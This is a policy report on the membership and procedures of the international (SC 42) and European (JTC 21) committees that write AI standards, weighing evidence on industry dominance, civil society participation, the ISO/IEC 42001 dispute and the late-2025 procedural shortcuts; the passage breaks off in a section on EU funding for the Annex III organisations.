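# Who writes ISO/IEC and European AI standards: industry dominance and civil society participation

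## How AI standards are written and who has a vote

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, test methods or vocabulary for a product, a service or the way an organisation works. Two committees write the artificial intelligence (AI) standards covered in this report. The international one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European one is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. It writes the standards that support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems.

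Critics say that large firms and consultancies dominate both committees, while consumer groups, trade unions, academics and people affected by AI systems have little involvement. Standards bodies and the European Commission reply that the work needs industry's expertise and that participation in AI standards is wider than usual. Assessing these claims requires some knowledge of procedure, because attending a meeting, commenting on a draft and voting on it are separate rights held by different people.

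### SC 42: one country, one vote

The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in the United Kingdom or DIN in Germany. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size, and observing countries have none. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists 65 national bodies as members, 25 of them observers. It gives the number of voting members as 40 on one page and 45 on another, but only 40 fits the total. More than 800 experts work in the committee's groups, and about 250 people attend a plenary. ANSI provides the secretariat. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since its creation, and his term runs to the end of 2027.

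Companies and charities cannot join SC 42. Someone who wants to take part normally joins a mirror committee, the national group that settles a country's position and from which the national body picks experts for international work. According to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), the national level is the weak point of this arrangement, because the views of consumer groups and unions may never reach the international committee if few of them sit on the mirror committee. ECOS is an environmental coalition with a stake in the matter, but CEN and CENELEC also worked on the analysis.

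ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, followed the usual process. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a justification study in April 2020 and approved the project plan in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Working group 1 then drafted the standard. In a working group, individual experts propose and debate text, and nobody votes by country. The editor maintains the draft, and the convenor, who chairs the group, judges when the draft has consensus.

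The text then goes back to the countries, first as a committee draft for comment and later as a draft international standard for a vote. This vote comes near the end of the process, when the experts have already settled most of the wording. One such ballot, on guidance for human oversight of AI, was to run for twelve weeks from 24 November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, four years after the advisory group began.

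Organisations that work across borders can also take part through liaison, which lets them follow the work and comment on drafts but not vote. Category A gives access to the whole committee's work, and Category C only to that of a working group. Category B is for intergovernmental bodies that want to stay informed, and SC 42 has no liaisons in this category.

ISO lists 25 organisations in Category A, including the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum, several industry associations, Consumers International, the trade union body ETUC, and Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small European firms. Category C has three: the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a trade association for testing and certification companies, and the European Parliament. Like ETUC, the Commission and the Parliament have no vote in SC 42, although the Commission proposed the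 AI Act and the Parliament was one of the two institutions that passed it.

### JTC 21: more people in the room, the same voters

JTC 21 also works through national delegations, and only the national standards bodies vote. It differs in that Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, gives four EU-funded organisations special status as participants: SBS for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers. They are usually called Annex III organisations, after the annex that sets the criteria for this status. SBS represents businesses, so the group is not the same as civil society.

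The four Annex III organisations may join any CEN or CENELEC technical committee or working group without applying. They sit on technical committees as observers and in working groups as experts with the same rights as the other members. They also have what ECOS describes as a right of opinion, which lets them put their support or opposition on record when national bodies vote on a draft, although their opinion does not count towards the result.

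Other groups also take part. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the JTC 21 plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC says the non-profits present included Equinet (the network of national equality bodies), the children's rights group 5Rights and ForHumanity, and that people from SaferAI came as members of national delegations. The Commission has seven officials registered as observers, who explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write the standards and cannot vote.

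EN 18286 was the first standard to go through the whole process. It sets out how providers of AI systems can run a quality management system that meets the AI Act. Working group 2, with SBS as convenor, drafted it. Outsiders could not see the text until the public enquiry, because CEN and CENELEC rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, with a closing date of 22 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.

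During a public enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without belonging to it, though doing so is not always convenient. DIN (2026) published its German version on 20 February, took comments until 20 April and sold copies from €149.80. The whole comment period fell after the European closing date, so the comments probably came too late to have much effect on the European text.

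After the enquiry, the working group deals with the comments and the national bodies hold a formal vote. For EN 18286 the vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. Later AI standards may skip the formal vote. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* describes emergency measures that let CEN and CENELEC publish a draft straight after a positive vote at the enquiry. This would save time but remove one of the two points at which an Annex III organisation can file an opinion.

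### Why a seat in JTC 21 gives no seat in SC 42

The Annex III organisations get their rights from an EU regulation and from CEN and CENELEC's own rules. Neither the regulation nor those rules apply to ISO and IEC, which are private international bodies. An organisation that wants to follow SC 42 directly has to apply for liaison status, which the committee's national members decide on, and it has to apply separately to every other committee it wants to follow. The liaison rules set no deadline for handling a request, so a group can miss the stage when its comments would have mattered. ECOS reports that some ISO and IEC committees have turned down its requests and those of ETUC and SBS. ETUC and SBS have liaison status in SC 42, while ANEC and ECOS do not appear on the committee's liaison list.

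This matters more because European and international standards overlap a great deal. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC, one body can lead work on a text that both then adopt. About 40% of the European standards that support EU legislation are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC publications.

SC 42 leads the work on a standard for logging, one of the subjects the AI Act covers. Logging is the automatic recording of what an AI system does. ANEC can comment on the draft in the European enquiry, but it has no right to attend the international meeting that decides what to do with the comments. It may find an ally there in Consumers International or a friendly national delegation, but it cannot argue its case itself.

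### What makes the authorship matter

Some standards have legal force in the EU, which is why people outside the industry care who writes them. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC or ETSI write at the Commission's request. When the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

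A company is allowed to prove compliance without following the standard, but in practice following it can be the only way. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, pointed this out in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it replaced that request with one that fitted the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2025. The committee missed both deadlines. The second request ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set out the core duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. These duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight,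 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The request also covers quality management and conformity assessment.

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have made it matter more who writes harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over building material, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. It reasoned partly that the Commission requests the standard, subjects the work to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result before citing it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused to give two non-profit groups copies of harmonised standards. The Court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards because they have legal effects.

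It is disputed how far the Court's 2024 ruling applies to the drafting of standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that if the standards are law, the process that produces them must be open, including the names and employers of the experts. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission took the narrower view that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission's reading fits the Court's reasoning, which is based on legal effects, but it means that the strongest right of access applies only after the choices have been made.

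The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard. Under the AI Act, it can also adopt common specifications, its own technical rules, where standards are missing or inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to adopt any. Once a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. The Commission says it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the procedure is sound and the text matches the law.

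That division of labour is easier to defend for the strength of a toy or a lift cable than for some of the standards JTC 21 is writing. The AI Act uses harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which critics call a first. The European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices". The draft standard on bias, for example, raises the question of how much a company's view of what is unwanted should count, which is hardly an engineering question. As ETUC summarised it in December 2025, the draft covers how to measure and treat bias in AI systems, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification of the system.

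### Where the standards stand in December 2026

One AI standard, EN 18286, now has this legal force. The Official Journal had cited none when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July, and a Commission decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which is somewhat exaggerated. The standard deals with Article 17 of the Act, on a provider's quality management. The Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for that article.

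The rest were still in development in late October 2026, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They include the standards on bias, data and human oversight, which involve the most choices about rights. Commission officials told the Copenhagen plenary that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission has not asked for standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies instead to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

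The delay has already changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should wait until standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The amendment of 8 July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one of its reasons. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties apply on those dates even if JTC 21 has not finished the standards.

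## Counts of who sits on the committees

No published list shows who writes JTC 21's standards and which organisations they work for. CEN and CENELEC keep a membership list on a platform that requires a login. As the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026, the only affiliation on that list is the national standards body that appointed each expert. A Commission official with access can see that someone belongs to the German delegation, but not whether she works for a university or a software company. Anyone counting how many experts represent each interest has to rely on what the experts disclose about themselves.

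A campaign group and one of JTC 21's own task groups have both tried to count who sits on the committees. The campaign group found that most members came from companies and consultancies, while the Commission reads the task group's results as showing a majority from outside industry.

### JTC 21: two counts and two majorities

For *Bias baked in* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few from conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143 names.

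Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 78 people, or 55% of the sample. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 (20%) were outside these four groups.

The report's headcount alone does not support its subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US corporations, as many as represented civil society. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. These firms were unusual in having several representatives each, but together they were a small minority of the sample.

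Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that some members do not mention JTC 21 online and that its researchers could not confirm everyone who did, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The group sees no reason to think that some kinds of member report their involvement more readily than others, which seems too confident. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee that writes its standards. Some companies may prefer their staff to keep quiet, which would push the figures the other way, but nobody has measured either effect.

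The other count comes from JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group, which ETUC chairs. The group ran a questionnaire for committee members and experts from 14 to 31 March 2025, according to ETUC (2025). It asked them about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. It also asked about their experience in standardisation, the time they gave to the work, and how well they knew the AI Act and fundamental rights issues.

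Of the 195 eligible participants, 146 (75%) answered, but ETUC warns that the answers may not be representative. The task group circulated the results internally in August 2025 and presented them at the Copenhagen plenary in November. By February 2026 the JTC 21 website had a summary, while the results the Commission cites are on the closed platform.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents "represent more than half of ...". It gave no separate figure for any of the four groups and did not define "independents".

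The questionnaire can show only that these groups made up more than half of the 146 people who answered, which means at least 74. A majority of all 195 participants would be 98. If only 74 respondents came from outside industry, at least 24 of the 49 people who did not answer would also have to come from outside industry to reach that majority. That is quite possible, but people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and the Commission's sentence does not account for this.

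A year earlier, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025), the European Commission acknowledged that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures then, so this was only an impression. The 2026 reply does not explain why the Commission's description of the committee changed.

### Whether both counts can be right

Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with the companies, reasoning that they may be speaking for corporate clients. If consultants are counted as outside industry, the industry share falls from 55% to 38% (54 of 143).

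Counting only some of the consultants as independent could reverse the majority. If the 29 people outside the four groups are all officials or others with no business interest, then together with the academics, think tanks and civil society they make up 65 of the 143 people, seven short of a majority. A self-employed consultant filling in a form might well describe himself as independent, and if seven of the 24 consultants did so, the membership would fit the Commission's description. If some of the 29 do work for business, more than seven consultants would have to describe themselves that way.

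ETUC's account of the Copenhagen plenary lists SBS, which represents small businesses, under civil society. If the questionnaire results also count people from small firms as civil society, that would raise the reported share from outside industry.

The two counts also covered different people. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members when Corporate Europe Observatory made its list, the researchers missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would then make up 39% of the whole committee if none of the 57 belonged to that group, and about 68% if all of them did. The European Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts, so the range is wider than this.

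These sums show only the possible effect of classification and sampling on the counts. Measuring the actual effect would require sorting the people in both counts into the same categories.

The counts do not necessarily conflict on civil society's share, the point that matters most to critics. Civil society made up 9% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. The majority in the Commission's count combines civil society with officials, academics and independents, so it could include very few consumer advocates or trade unionists.

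### The national committees behind the votes

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the members of three mirror committees. These figures are more reliable because they are based on published membership lists. The table combines them with industry percentages from the same research, as reported by the Euronews journalist Cynthia Kroet in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

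| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (sample) | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | no figure | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | about 50% | about 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | no figure | no figure |

Civil society's 2% share of the British committee is two people. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no civil society percentage for the Netherlands but notes that the Dutch committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. The French committee had several participants each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM.

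In France and the UK, civil society had a smaller share of the national committee than of the JTC 21 sample. This fits ECOS's complaint that civil society participation is weakest at national level. The gap may be partly because EU law gives the Annex III organisations a place at European level but not in each country. Only national bodies can vote, so the low national figures matter more for votes than the higher European one.

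Three committees are a small sample because 22 European countries had people at the Copenhagen plenary. Few national bodies publish their membership, and those that do may not be typical. Countries with small AI industries could have quite different committees, perhaps with more officials or more foreign companies.

Only the British figures include any information on company size. Large corporations and multinationals made up a quarter of the committee and held roughly half of industry's seats. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) repeats a common claim that large multinationals supply most of the participation in standardisation, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The paper cites a 2019 work, which predates the creation of JTC 21 in 2021. The claim may still be true of hours worked, which membership lists do not record.

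### Thinner evidence on SC 42

No comparable count exists for the international committee. The most recent breakdown of ISO participants that Corporate Europe Observatory could find was in a 2004 study. Industry was the largest group, and together with consultants it made up half of the participants. Fewer than one in ten were academics or researchers, and 3% came from non-governmental organisations.

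The study came out 13 years before ISO and IEC created SC 42, and it covered ISO's work in general, most of which has nothing to do with AI. It shows that complaints about the balance of interests in ISO had some basis long before AI standards existed, but its figures don't show each group's share of SC 42 today.

People active in both committees told the campaign group that JTC 21 is more diverse and that the international level is "nearly exclusively Big Tech", but they gave no numbers. JTC 21 being more diverse is plausible, since the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in SC 42. The "Big Tech" description seems exaggerated for a committee with more than 800 experts from dozens of countries.

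Better information is available about the people who run SC 42. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the chair was a vice president of Huawei's research and development arm, and that the convenors of the working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and the chip company NVIDIA, as well as a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. ISO still lists Wael Diab as chair, but its public page on the committee does not give his employer or name the convenors. Some convenors may have changed jobs or left their posts since the report.

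A count by nationality would list Diab, the chair, as American and would not show his link to a Chinese company. The convenors' employers probably matter more than his for the content of standards, because a convenor judges when a working group has reached consensus. But there are only a few such posts, and knowing who holds them reveals little about the other participants.

After a Canadian proposal to make it easier to join the work, SC 42 ran a survey until September 2025 on how national bodies recruit and keep members. ETUC's short account of the survey mentions no question about the interests those members represent.

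### The case for a large industry role

In January 2025 the European Commission called the industry majority it then saw "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with technical skills and knowledge of the industry. It added that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part in writing them.

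This is a good argument for having companies on the committee. A logging standard written without anyone who has built and run an AI system would probably be unusable. It is a weaker argument for any particular share of the seats, since it would still apply if companies held a third of them. It is also weaker for standards that involve discrimination law, in which software companies have no special expertise. The Commission seems to accept this, since it points out that it stressed the need to gather expertise in fundamental rights in its request to CEN and CENELEC.

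The Commission also says that experts from civil society, especially those in law and fundamental rights who represent consumers and workers, are "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". It names ANEC, ETUC, 5Rights, Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit among the organisations taking part. It gives no figures for AI or for the other fields.

Even so, the claim is probably right. Camille Dornier, a critic who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that there is more participation in AI standardisation. She wanted to see the votes before deciding whether it made any difference. The comparison is also a weak test, because committees on lifts or toys rarely have to decide what counts as unfair treatment, and a committee that does ought to have more people from equality bodies and consumer groups.

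### What the headcounts miss

A committee member may do most of the drafting or none of it. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. If other committees are similar, most people on their membership lists have little influence on the text, and corporate representatives could make up a larger or smaller share of the writers than of the other members.

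Civil society organisations also differ in how much they participate. According to the European Commission, ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and ETUC is active in several, while ECOS seems to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions. A list of organisations would count all three equally. The task group's question about time commitments should help show these differences, as should its plan to compare the survey data with attendance at plenary meetings. Plenary attendance is an imperfect measure, though, because most drafting happens in the working groups.

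Consultants are hard to classify in any count because they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. At a JTC 21 meeting, the other participants learn only their names and countries. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people in the sample of 143. A consultant's client could be a multinational, a small firm or a ministry, and some consultants may have no client for this work. Classifying them all as industry or all as independent is therefore a guess.

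The number of seats also does not determine whose view prevails, because a group that is well represented in the drafting can still lose when the national bodies vote. ETUC reports that the draft of EN 18286 did not get enough support from the national bodies at the public enquiry. It fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represent, and it drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard only after the working group had dealt with the comments. A breakdown of those comments by type of organisation, showing which ones changed the text, would measure influence better than a headcount.

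## How companies influence the drafts: interviews and drafting records

CEN and CENELEC keep drafts, comments and minutes inside the committees, so outsiders cannot check who proposed which sentence. Most of what outsiders know about influence comes from interviews with committee members, many of them anonymous. The best documented case is ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, because a dispute over its use in Europe made public who edited it, what critics objected to and how the dispute ended.

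### Three sets of interviews

The earliest interviews appear in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), published while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The institute, a British research body, spoke mainly to members of JTC 21's working groups, and also held interviews, workshops and polls with civil society organisations. Most of the experts described prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time required, complex procedures and industry dominance. The institute calls its research inconclusive because it reached only a few people. The research is useful mainly as a sign that these complaints began before most of the drafting.

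The most detailed study is a Télécom Paris doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025). It reports on interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. The interviewees, all anonymous, included academics, consumer representatives, officials, and people from both small firms and the largest technology companies. Gornet also joined the French standards body, AFNOR, and sat in on working group 4 from June 2023. Ten of the 16 experts had registered through AFNOR, so the sample leans French. Gornet thinks most of them agreed to talk mainly to defend their own positions. Two interviewees, one of them an academic, made many of the harshest accusations. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) uses the same interviews, so the two publications count as one study.

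As a member, Gornet could also see the list of 218 people registered for working group 4, and she looked up their employers. Her count avoids the main weakness of the 143-name sample, which relied on what people disclosed online. Almost a third of the group worked for transnational companies. She classes three quarters as private sector, but that category includes everyone outside government and academia, even consumer groups. Consumer, worker and other partner organisations had 12 members, about 6%.

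Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people for its January 2025 investigation. Some are named, including Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, but several of the most serious claims come from unnamed interviewees. Corporate Europe Observatory is also a campaign group, and it chose which quotations to print. Its interviewees may overlap with Gornet's, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had interviewed different people.

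### One company in several delegations

A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each. Its employees then sit on several mirror committees and can bring the same position to JTC 21 from different countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a small German firm may send someone to DIN, while Google can send people to many countries. The owner of a small firm similarly told Gornet that the people who designed the national system did not foresee companies being present in every delegation at once.

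An academic told Gornet that seven people from seven countries objected to a proposal within ten seconds, and that all seven worked for the same team leader. An anonymous expert gave Corporate Europe Observatory an almost identical account, so both accounts may come from the same person. But two other interviewees described similar behaviour to Gornet, and Camille Dornier, formerly of BEUC, said on the record that she had seen experts from one company defend each other's comments from different delegations.

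Plenaries do not show participants' employers. The code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other's employers, and the academic feared that pointing out that two participants shared an employer could breach it. Most of the drafting happens in working groups, however, and the same academic said that most of these now ask members to show their employer.

Some companies' employees also head national delegations and present their country's position at plenaries. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft also hosted the February 2024 plenary in its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. A head of delegation is not allowed to depart from the national position, but one anonymous expert said that tone and timing matter, and that a head can abstain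 in a way that makes others object. That power seems fairly small, and the same person probably has more influence inside the national committee while it is still settling its position.

A company can reportedly hire a consultant where it has no office, and the consultant need not name the client. Four of Gornet's interviewees described this practice. The academic thought Chinese companies used it most, to counter American ones, and an expert from industry agreed but added that American companies do it too. Neither study links any consultant to a specific client, so this is the least substantiated of the mechanisms, although a concealed practice would leave little evidence.

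### First texts and long meetings

Drafting often begins with no text and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as risk management can submit it, and the other participants then work from its structure and vocabulary. Shrishak pointed out that the closer the finished standard is to the company's policy, the cheaper it is for the company to comply.

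Small firms do this too. The small-firm owner told Gornet that he or she wanted as many countries as possible to adopt the firm's definitions, because its product would then match the standard. Large companies also have people to defend a text through years of meetings. The owner spent about 300 hours a year on one working group. The academic had up to 11 hours of meetings a week across JTC 21 and SC 42, some simultaneous and some late at night. Company experts generally do this work as part of their job, while academics get no extra pay from their universities and have to apply for travel grants. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

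One of Gornet's interviewees said a member can also drag out meetings as a tactic, rejecting every new wording of a sentence and using up three hours on a paragraph until experts with other jobs give up. Several interviewees said some companies want no standard at all, or a vague one, and argue against metrics by saying the field is too immature.

A vague standard is poor evidence of this tactic, however, because other people want vague standards for different reasons. Gornet found that civil society representatives preferred duties to document and disclose, because they saw transparency as the only way a standard could protect fundamental rights. Company experts wanted firms to set their own thresholds. Both preferences lead to a standard without numerical thresholds. Computer scientists, mostly from universities, wanted the most technical detail.

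### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must set its own requirements for how its AI should perform, document them and show that it meets them. A certifier can then check that it has done so. The standard sets no thresholds. One of Gornet's interviewees defended this, arguing that technology and practice change too quickly for fixed values. A consumer representative thought it left too much to the company being certified.

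Marta Janczarski of Microsoft was the editor for the item in both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. An anonymous expert active in both committees told the group that large technology companies, particularly American ones, pushed hard to use the standard as the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. They had an ordinary commercial reason, since a company that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two.

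The trouble was that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a company sells software that sorts job applications and wrongly rejects older candidates, the risk to the company is a lawsuit or a lost customer, which it can weigh against what the software earns. The Act deals with the risk to the candidates. The anonymous expert said the ISO definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". Hallensleben raised a separate problem, that the standard is about an organisation and its processes while the Act is about products.

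The European Commission came to much the same conclusion. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems, and ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. (Gornet's thesis connects the dispute to Article 9, on risk management, instead.) JTC 21 agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. On 14 October 2025, working group 2 unanimously approved its own draft, which became EN 18286.

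Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, though no other source confirms the figure. Some of its interviewees suspected that companies wanted such delays so that the work would stay in SC 42. They may be right, but Gornet's interviewees attributed JTC 21's slow progress overall to waiting for the Commission's request and to changes in the committee's plans. One expert said it took two years to write the two paragraphs that launched the trustworthiness standard.

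The case shows that a Microsoft employee edited an international standard written from an organisation's point of view, and that its supporters tried to give it a role in EU law, but it does not show that Microsoft introduced that point of view. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* explains that SC 42 built the standard on a common ISO/IEC template for management systems. Information security standards use the same template, and the focus on the organisation may well have come from it. According to the anonymous expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21, which suggests that critics were absent from SC 42 as much as that anyone overruled them.

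The European process worked here, at least for Article 17, helped by a legal text to measure the standard against and a Commission willing to say no. But ETUC reported that CEN and CENELEC still put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry, from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, as an ordinary European standard separate from the one meant to support the Act.

Other international texts play a larger part in JTC 21's work. In late 2024, the committee's public progress chart listed more than a third of its projects as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found editors listed for seven of those international standards. Six of the editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. JTC 21 has, for example, adopted the ISO/IEC terminology standard. According to the academic whom Gornet interviewed, that standard defines transparency in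 terms of a system's outputs and leaves out the system itself. European standards that use the word have to follow that definition, which suits companies that do not want to open their systems to inspection.

### Industry's case for its role

Named companies say little about this in the interview studies. An Oracle executive promised on LinkedIn that the company would help make standards "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all", but offered little argument. Two experts from very large technology companies, whom Gornet does not name, made a fuller case. They accepted that others distrust their employers but said the work needs their perspective. One of them called industry the driving force of standardisation because it brings both innovation and resources, and also said that doing standardisation means lobbying.

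Some people outside those companies agree that the work needs them. The small-firm owner, who would like transnational companies to have their own delegations, admitted that these companies have experience and get things done. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would bar companies that provide AI systems from taking part.

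Standards bodies need companies' knowledge, but that does little to justify one company speaking through several delegations. Although seven engineers from the same firm may each know something different, they add no expertise if they all repeat one position.

Defenders can also point to the rule of consensus, which stops a company from outvoting everyone else in a working group. Gornet's interviewees described consensus as broad agreement without sustained opposition, and one put the usual majority at about two thirds. Objectors are supposed to give good reasons. The rule protects a trade union or a small firm from being ignored, but it also helps anyone who would be happy with no standard, since blocking a text takes fewer allies than passing one. Companies do not always take the same side, and Gornet reports that Chinese companies sometimes join academics in opposing American proposals.

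Delegates must follow their national position, which limits what a company's employee can do at a plenary. This is a weaker safeguard against company influence if the employee's colleagues helped write that position.

Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that their work in the drafting groups was improving protection against violations of fundamental rights. One representative told Gornet that the strategy was to contribute as much as possible, and others described alliances with academics and small firms. Another interviewee recalled that industry at first opposed the trustworthiness framework, and that the Commission's support helped the framework go ahead. None of them points to a specific clause that civil society changed, perhaps because of the confidentiality rules. Their claims of success rest on the same kind of evidence as the claims about corporate tactics, so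 a reader who accepts one should probably give some weight to the other.

### The shortcuts of late 2025

In autumn 2025, with the requested standards badly late, CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. On 30 September their technical board stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. In mid-October it also decided, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), that a small drafting group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. A draft that received a positive vote at the enquiry could skip the formal vote.

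ETUC confirmed both changes in its November newsletter. It added that some working group experts had raised concerns and that the committee's chair had drawn up a plan in response. CEN-CENELEC called the package "exceptional and temporary" and said it had consulted the Annex III organisations. The announcement does not name the drafting group's members or their employers.

Choosing people who are already active favours those who have had the time to take part. ANEC might be included, but an organisation that only monitors the work probably would not. The academic whom Gornet interviewed estimated that only around fifteen people were truly active across all the working groups, so the change may be smaller in practice than it is formally. A smaller group could even help by making it harder to wear others out in long meetings.

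Skipping the vote has a clearer drawback, because the working group leaves the comments for the next version of the standard if the enquiry vote is positive. Countries that want a change can vote against the draft, but consumer groups can only comment. If enough countries vote yes, those comments don't affect the first version that companies follow. EN 18286 did not take this route, because it failed to get enough support at its enquiry. The Commission also promised to check each requested standard before its enquiry, which should catch conflicts with the law earlier.

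The new timetable set strict time limits for dealing with comments, but the overlap between drafts may be harder for a small organisation to manage. In December 2025, ETUC listed the enquiry on EN 18286 as closing on 22 January 2026 and the one on logging as closing on 10 February. It expected the two trustworthiness drafts to go out for enquiry on 23 January and 11 February, and the conformity assessment draft by the end of February. A large company can give each draft to a different person, while a consumer group or union with one or two specialists has to choose which ones to read properly.

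## Funding, official scrutiny and reform

The number of experts a consumer group or trade union can pay largely determines how many drafts it can follow. The EU provides most of this funding for the four Annex III organisations. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it grants an average of €1.65 million a year to SBS, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC.

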